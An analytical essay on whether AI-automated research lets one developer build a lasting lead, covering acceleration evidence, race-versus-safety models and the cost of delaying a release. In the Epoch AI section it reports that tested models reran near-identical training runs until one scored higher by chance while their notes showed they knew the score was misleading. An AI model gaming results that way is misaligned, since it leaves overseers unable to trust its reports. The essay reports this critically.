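Let capability mean the amount of useful work that a developer's AI can do on a given set of chips, and suppose it doubles every D months. If a follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, but L months later, the leader's capability is

2^(L/D)

times the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
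|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A follower can therefore do much worse without falling further behind in time. One that is three months behind trails by half a doubling at the slowest pace in the table and by three doublings at the fastest.

The same applies to sales. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, if one of two otherwise equal rivals is six months behind, they split the market about 80/20. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would lead to a 94/6 split. This assumes that customers would care as much about the extra capability as they do now, which is doubtful for jobs that existing models already do well.

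Faster progress might change the lag, depending on why the follower is behind. A follower with fewer chips is behind by some ratio of effective compute, and faster progress makes up a given ratio in less time. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, helped by distillation, lagged by about six months when effective compute grew 12-fold a year. If better research methods raised that growth to 144-fold a year and both developers had them, the lag would be three months. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a follower that learns of each new method six months late falls further behind when the leader is finding methods faster.

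A permanent lead depends more on secrecy than on AI-driven research itself. If every developer can automate its research at about the same time and knows roughly the same methods, they all progress faster, and a developer that is behind can still compete.

### Harder problems, scarce chips and leaks

Progress might not keep speeding up, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the efficiency of its software doubles in six months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes six months. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the doublings take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process first. If each needs three times as much, the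 doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down.

Nobody knows which of these cases is right. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considers what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. These estimates rely heavily on judgement, because the evidence on how fast research gets harder comes from human researchers.

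A limit on software efficiency would also end the lead. Suppose efficiency can double ten more times before it reaches a ceiling, each doubling takes a month, and the follower starts three months late. The leader reaches the ceiling after ten months, when its software is eight times as efficient as the follower's. The follower catches up three months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those three months to get something the follower couldn't copy, such as most of the world's new chips.

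A shortage of chips could slow progress well before any such ceiling. Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this needn't mean eight times as much research, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, a project that used to take 100 days takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56 days, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed if the rest of the time went into waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

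AI could take over those decisions too, but its experiments would still need chips. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, ask how much faster progress would be if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute under one way of measuring experiments, but hardly helped under another.

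If chips are the bottleneck, automation helps the developer with the most compute, which isn't necessarily the one with the best model. Running AI researchers also uses a lot of compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, or nearly $6 million over 250 working days. If Anthropic began to pull ahead, two of its competitors, Google and SpaceX, would own many of the machines it was using, and SpaceX could take its machines back at short notice.

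Leaks are harder to predict. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it has methods that its rivals lack and could use. As AI does more of the research, departing employees may take less of the know-how with them. But a thief who copied the leader's model would get its whole AI research workforce at once, though not the chips to run it at full scale.

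### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario in which AI research creates a lead. By September 2027 in the scenario, the leading American developer makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, which has stolen one of its models, is about two months behind. At 50 times the normal pace, a two-month gap equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

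Even so, the follower doesn't lose everything, because in both of the scenario's endings the Chinese AI is still strong enough to make a deal with the American one. In one ending, AI systems then kill nearly everyone, so coming first doesn't protect the leading developer either.

Davidson set out a more general argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, if two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is twice as large, it stays twice as large. AI could change this if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more chips and robots, which do more work and research. Suppose an economy of size Y grows according to

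dY/dt = aY².

A country that starts at size Y₀ then reaches Y₀/(1 − aY₀t) at time t. If one country starts at 2 and another at 1, the larger one reaches 20 when the smaller is at 1.8, which makes it eleven times as large. The larger country can end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

The argument is harder to apply to a company, which starts from a far smaller base. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is about 0.06% of a world economy of more than $110 trillion. If that revenue grew tenfold a year, as it had until early 2026, after three years it would equal about half of today's world output. But a company growing that fast would need vast numbers of chips, power stations and factories, and would have to buy most of them from other firms. Those suppliers could raise their prices and take much of the gain, and they could also sell to the company's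 rivals.

If a company grew by selling AI, its customers would also share the benefits, and some would use the models to build competing products, including AI. To outgrow everyone else, the company would have to reserve its best models for its own work, giving up income from customers just when it needed to buy a huge amount of equipment.

Governments would probably intervene if AI-driven research were giving one company a permanent lead and the power that comes with it. They could tax the company, take it over or force it to share its models. They also control access to the few firms that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But a government might prefer to protect its own country's leader and cut off foreign followers. Intervention could therefore make a lead permanent as easily as end it, and a developer's nationality might matter more than the quality of its models.

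### How much of this is happening?

The most quoted evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

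The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. What a doubling means is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The real rate of progress can therefore change even while the doubling time stays the same.

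Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. Research also takes judgement, which METR tried to test by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

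OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's work give much shorter times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models, this time requiring success in 80% of attempts. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Some of the tasks in these records may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

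These figures are compatible with agents often doing hours of work by themselves. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. But the agents aren't reliable enough on tasks of that length for people to stop checking their work. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on the software that runs finished models.

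### Can AI make a discovery of its own?

Epoch AI tested this more directly with an evaluation in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

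Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol's method initially appeared to produce 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for this and for results outside the rules, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15% of the gain. Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their own notes show they knew this score was misleading. A human would therefore have to check everything they reported, so automation would save less time.

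Epoch AI also tested models with prior knowledge of the method. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. These results suggest that knowing a rival's method isn't enough to reproduce it with AI alone, so a lagging developer would still need good researchers to make use of a leak.

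This is one discovery, and earlier models would have done much worse. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases that support the same conclusion. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who set the questions rejected both results. So in 2026, AI could do much of the work of AI research but couldn't yet replace the people in charge of it.

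### Is Anthropic improving twice as fast?

A developer can pull ahead without full automation if it speeds up more than its rivals do. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to measuring this. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data, including scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

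*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Other reasonable analyses of the scores put the total anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

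Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could attribute the rise to a single jump with Claude Mythos, after which progress returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. This matters for rivals because they can eventually match a single jump, but sustained faster progress widens the lead every month.

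The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, an early sign of a lead that grows by itself. METR offered two mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic disagreed. Even the people with the best access can't tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research, so a rival has little chance of knowing whether it has fallen behind.

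### Google's two answers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress as of October, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

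That same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further on November 29, calling it a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). AI now helps Google's researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors, but Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people (Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026)).

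The October report is better evidence of the size of the effect, because it compares scores over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave an overall impression in an interview and had new models to promote. Both could still be right, since the later Gemini 4 models came out after the report. AI could also have been essential to Google's progress without speeding it up, if the remaining problems had become harder and progress would otherwise have slowed.

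### How to tell if leads are widening

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on a capability index and a follower is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower does the same six months later, the gap grows to 15 points but the lag is still six months. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year the follower is 22.5 points and nine months behind, and the lag keeps growing. Since the gap in points grows in both cases, the lag in months is needed to tell whether the leader is pulling away or everyone is progressing faster.

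By this test, Google has kept up with Anthropic so far. Google was at least level with Anthropic when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If Anthropic had then moved at twice Google's pace for eleven months from an equal start, Google would have been five and a half months behind by October 2026. But Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led Artificial Analysis's index that month. Either Google sped up too, or most of Anthropic's acceleration was in models and skills that the index didn't cover. Published lags for open-weight models haven't clearly grown either.

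Released models could hide a growing lead, though, because a leader that was pulling away might keep its best model for its own research. Its rivals would then seem to be catching up, but only with a product that was no longer a priority for the leader. A growing delay between finishing a model and selling it would be a warning sign, especially if the leader's research was speeding up faster than its spending on compute was growing. Another bad sign for followers would be if AI could match human discoveries in tests like Epoch AI's while rivals took longer to reproduce each breakthrough.

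Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI now publishes figures on its agents, its experiments and its own version of Epoch's index, and Google has begun to release similar data. Anthropic, the developer with the strongest evidence of acceleration, has kept most of the details from its rivals, which also keeps them from the public.

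## How does fear of losing change developers' speed and safety?

A developer that thinks a rival's lead could become permanent has a strong reason to hurry, and will hurry even if it is wrong about the lead. How much it hurries depends on the prize gap, which is the difference between what the winner and a loser of the race get.

### Racing for the difference

Economists often model a race as a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort, a form that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. Suppose the winner gets W and every loser gets L. A developer that spends x, while its rivals together spend y, can expect to end up with

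L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x.

It keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. The L at the front plays no part in that decision, because the developer gets at least L whatever it spends. When N equal rivals all reason this way, each spends

(N − 1)/N² × (W − L).

If three developers race for a prize of $90 billion and the losers get nothing, each developer spends two ninths of the prize, or $20 billion. If each loser gets $60 billion instead, the gap between winning and losing is only $30 billion, and each developer spends $6.7 billion. A larger prize raises spending only if it widens that gap. With $150 billion for the winner and $60 billion for each loser, the gap would be $90 billion and each developer would again spend $20 billion.

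Developers' spending depends on how large they believe the gap between winning and losing is. Suppose a loser would keep $60 billion, but all three developers expect it to keep nothing. Each spends $20 billion instead of $6.7 billion, and none improves its chances of winning because the others also spend more. The mistake costs them $40 billion in total. Society may still gain from the faster progress, since Zhang and colleagues estimated that developers invest too little when benefits to customers are counted. However, their estimate leaves out accidents.

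Fear has less effect when only one developer feels it than when the whole industry does. With two rivals and a true gap of $30 billion, each would spend $7.5 billion. If one thinks the gap is $90 billion and the other knows this, the first spends $16.9 billion and the second cuts its spending to $5.6 billion, because the same money now buys a smaller chance of winning.

Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. With a gap of $90 billion, two developers spend $45 billion in total and four spend $67.5 billion, although each of the four spends less than each of the two. Older models of patent races disagree about whether each firm spends less when it has more rivals. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms pay for their research in one lump sum at the start, and each invests less as more rivals join. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's model, firms pay as they go, and each invests more.

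### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In these contests, the only form of effort is spending money. A developer can also speed up by testing less or by moving chips from safety research to training. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down, and the winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The difference e is called enmity, and it equals the prize gap as a fraction of the prize.

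Suppose that the teams know one another's skill and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will do so if a win at that level of safety is worth more to it than the leader's win, that is, if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. The highest level of safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If e is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution and still wins.

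A leader with a rival close behind cannot slow down for safety without risking its lead. This helps explain why *Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. More teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models geopolitical rivals, concludes that dismantling safeguards for speed is rational if coming second seems like an infinite loss. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since no finite risk can outweigh an infinite loss. A company's owners can lose only a finite amount in the market, but managers who think they are racing for control of the future may still see losing as an infinite loss.

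*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the industry's resources, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

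Suppose, for example, that AGI brings either a gain of 100 for its developer or, with equal probability, a catastrophe that means a loss of 150 for every firm. The first firm to build it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, and the others can expect 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 150 = −75. All of them would be better off if nobody built it, but no firm can bring that about alone, and being first is still worth 50 more than being second. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda briefly explained why a firm would go on: "Because other firms are racing."

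In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because a firm can pay for safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, more resources raise that risk. A winner-take-most market slows the race by leaving fewer developers in it, but also speeds it up by widening the prize gap.

### When both sides can slow down

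In the models described so far, each firm chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances, and while the leader's technology is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three cases:

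- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), mutual restraint can't last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety, and each outcome is stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and g is one half. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety, each loses 10 points of profit growth from its own progress but regains 5 because its rival also slows. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a risk of at least 5% a year. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses 10 points and regains none, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk above 10% a year. If the risk is 7% a year, each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same.

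Greater fear of a rival's progress unexpectedly makes mutual restraint easier to sustain here. If β rises from 10% to 15%, the lower cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5%, because each firm gains less when both race. The upper cutoff stays at 10%, so neither firm is any more willing to slow down alone. A larger β therefore widens the range in which the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

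Restraint also depends on how soon firms see each other's new models. If firms delay revealing them, one can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With g at one half, six months of secret racing gives a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, restraint breaks down if the delay is too long.

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm also thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes, even though two rational firms would both prefer to stop. A developer known to believe that second place means ruin would look much like the type that never stops, so its rivals would have less reason to hold back.

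### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in months and probabilities. Its model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three own.

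Safety research gets 5% of the compute, and its results accumulate. In Gan's calibration, a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Delay therefore usually lowers the risk, although it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

The developers compete for a prize, and each month that a developer arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time, so arriving first is far from a guarantee of winning.

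A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the industry's cumulative hazard, roughly the total risk added up over the period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. π is the prize's share of the developers' total value at the end, which Gan sets at one half. The term Nr is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

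A common rule limits development speed for every developer at once. Under it, nobody gets ahead, and developers together take all of the danger into account. Another month of delay is then worth accepting if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%. Each rule in the table is the one that would maximise the developers' joint profits.

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
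|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month rule would nearly stop research on more capable models, which no developer has offered to do. Progress would continue only because installed compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. The rule with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it still leaves the risk close to 50%.

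Gan also varies how much the winner ends up with relative to each loser, which is four times as much in the main case. If a loser instead kept half as much as the winner, and κ stayed the same, racing developers would put 8% of their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If a loser kept only a tenth as much, which would be a near-existential loss, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%. Doubling both payoffs wouldn't change these results, because going faster raises a developer's risk of losing everything it owns, so its choice depends on the ratio between the payoffs rather than the gap in dollars.

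One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Milder restraint does only slightly better in proportion. A developer that cuts its research to 10% alone achieves 30% of what a common rule at 10% would.

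Extra safety work helps, but developers use part of the benefit to go faster. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the racers would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

If developers published every finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-weight releases come late and leave much of the method secret, so they would have only part of this effect. Still, the result connects the race to the evidence on catching up, because the faster rivals can copy a lead, the less reason a developer has to take risks to get one.

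### What Gan's numbers assume

Gan's model assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, then sets κ to produce that result, so it doesn't measure how strongly competition drives developers. At 50%, another month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the shared danger explain 0.75 points of that, and the model attributes the rest to competition for the prize. If real developers hurry because their managers underestimate the danger or want to make history, the model would attribute that to competition too.

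The 18 months and the 75% are also inputs. They are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

How much the contest explains also depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest before the shared danger closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. No single percentage is right because the two factors multiply each other.

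The result also weakens if AI is less dangerous. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it by 21 points instead of 69, and the contest explains between 20% and 69% of that reduction. Below about 12%, the contest can't explain a 50% research share in the model at all. At 10%, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that a developer would require to wait even without a prize for speed, so it would race at least that hard for other reasons. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, although their questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

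The model leaves out revenue during the race and harm to anyone other than the developers. Gan's calibration therefore supports the conclusion that, if AI is very dangerous and a head start is worth as much as the model assumes, a common rule would slow developers down far more than any of them would slow down alone.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and told them to act as companies developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

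In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, one unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always chose safe, and carried a 10% risk even in the most dangerous group. If both players in that group always chose unsafe, each would have a 90% risk of losing everything.

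The data didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their risk preferences, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

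The result in the title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. In one of the two full statistical models, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for being ahead, p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

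Even the significant result applies only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. In the simpler models, which average over these situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

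There is better evidence that people copy their opponents. Players whose opponent had made an unsafe choice in the previous round had about 80% higher odds of making one themselves in one full model and 90% higher odds in the other, and both results were clearly significant. In the simple contest, by contrast, a calm rival responds to a frightened one by spending less. Copying is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. But this analysis was exploratory too, and the researchers caution against reading it as causal.

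The experiment also can't show whether a smaller gap between winning and losing would make people more careful, because the prize was always 100 points. In a nine-round race, a player who chose the unsafe option eight times against an opponent who always chose it lost with about 17 points, while the winner had 118 if no setback occurred. Every group therefore faced nearly a winner-take-all race. To test the effect of fear, researchers would have to give some losers 60 points and others nothing.

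A player who was behind also had a reason to gamble, because the rules did not penalize losers for past unsafe choices. A serious accident at a real developer can harm the company whether or not it is winning, and it can harm everyone else too.

### Reasons to be careful anyway

Customers punish many kinds of unsafe product. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety and quality are often the same thing. Banks, for instance, are slow to adopt models that invent facts, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should therefore push developers to reduce frequent accidents that hurt paying customers.

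This works much less well for rare catastrophes. A customer can't tell which developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, and a developer that spends heavily to reduce that chance may see no benefit for years. Trout argues that start-ups worry more about falling behind than about a huge lawsuit, and cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. Trout proposes compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that proposal.

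Rough numbers support Trout's point. In the earlier example of two equal developers, the one that fell six months behind lost 24% of its revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, that would be about $16 billion a year. A 1% chance each year of an accident leading to a $20 billion judgment has an expected cost of $200 million a year. Liability would have to be far larger, or accidents far more likely, for the fear of being sued to be comparable to the fear of falling behind.

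A successful developer has more to lose. When Trout wrote, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and a $20 billion judgment could have crippled it. At its flotation value of $1.5 trillion, the same judgment would cost it just over 1% of its value, so a court could collect the money. In Gan's model, tripling what every developer keeps whether or not it wins would cut the racers' research share from 50% to 8%, because they would have more to lose in a catastrophe.

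Leaders can also be more careful if they are far enough ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader converts its whole lead into safety. In the cautious outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up, and then both move no faster than safety research. But the leader pauses only if safety research isn't too far behind and it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. A leader that expects its lead to grow by itself would give up much more by waiting.

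A hopeless laggard, on the other hand, may stop racing. Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 1983 that a firm slightly behind in a patent race can give up if it has no way to leap ahead. The simple contest has a milder version of this. Suppose that two rivals compete for a gap of $90 billion, but a dollar of the follower's spending counts for only k times as much as a dollar of the leader's. Each then spends

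$90 billion × k/(1 + k)².

If the two developers are equally effective, each spends $22.5 billion. If the follower is half as effective, each spends $20 billion. If it is a tenth as effective, each spends $7.4 billion, because the leader is very likely to win and neither gains much by spending more.

After falling behind, 01.AI stopped training its largest models, whereas Meta spent heavily to catch up. AI developers get another chance with every generation of models, so a company with enough money has less reason to give up than it would in a patent race, which ends when someone wins. But if it believed the next generation would permanently decide the race, it would have to choose between one last expensive attempt and giving up on frontier models.

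Fear of losing should therefore speed up developers most when they are nearly tied. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close enough that each could take the lead with its next release.

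## Can one developer slow down without losing its place?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh, Dario Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The sales data suggest that a developer can wait six weeks, and probably two or three months, without losing its place if it has a good model to release afterwards. But it would lose more than three times as much market share by waiting alone as by waiting with its rivals.

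### The cost of 60 to 90 days

Suppose a developer releases its next model 60 to 90 days late while its rivals carry on as planned. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model loses about 0.07 log points of revenue share a week, so after w weeks it keeps a fraction

e^(−0.07w)

of the share it had. That is 55% after 60 days and 41% after 90.

The developer as a whole would lose less, because some customers who leave a model usually move to the same developer's next one. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' rate of about 0.04 log points a week if a developer with 27% of the market waits alone, and their rate of 0.01 if all the closed developers wait.

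| Share lost by the end of the delay | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One model, at the usual rate of decline | 45% | 59% |
| A developer that waits alone | 29% | 40% |
| Each developer, if all closed developers wait | 8% | 12% |

Suppose a developer sells as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter, about $68 billion a year, and gets 40% of that from customers who switch as easily as OpenRouter's. Once its late model comes out, it needs about five and a half weeks to win back half of the lost share. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the delay and recovery together would cost about $3 billion for a 60-day delay and $5 billion for a 90-day one, or 4% to 7% of a year's revenue. If every customer could switch that easily, the cost would be $7 billion to $12 billion.

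Market growth would hide much of the loss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by 48% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a developer lost 24% of its revenue to rivals in such a quarter and the rest grew by 48%, it would still finish with 12% more revenue than it started with.

These estimates assume that the late model restores the developer's old position. If every later model also came out 90 days late, a 50/50 split between two equal rivals would become about 66/34 and stay there, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter sales. Whether the loss lasts depends partly on how the developer uses the delay. If its researchers keep testing methods, a training run that starts in January can produce a better model than one that started in November, so the developer loses less than you would expect from the length of the delay.

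A delay of this length therefore falls far short of eliminating a developer. Google and Meta both recovered after trailing the leaders for much longer. A company with losses like OpenAI's would find such a delay harder to withstand, because it would have to persuade investors to cover the shortfall.

### Developers that have held models back

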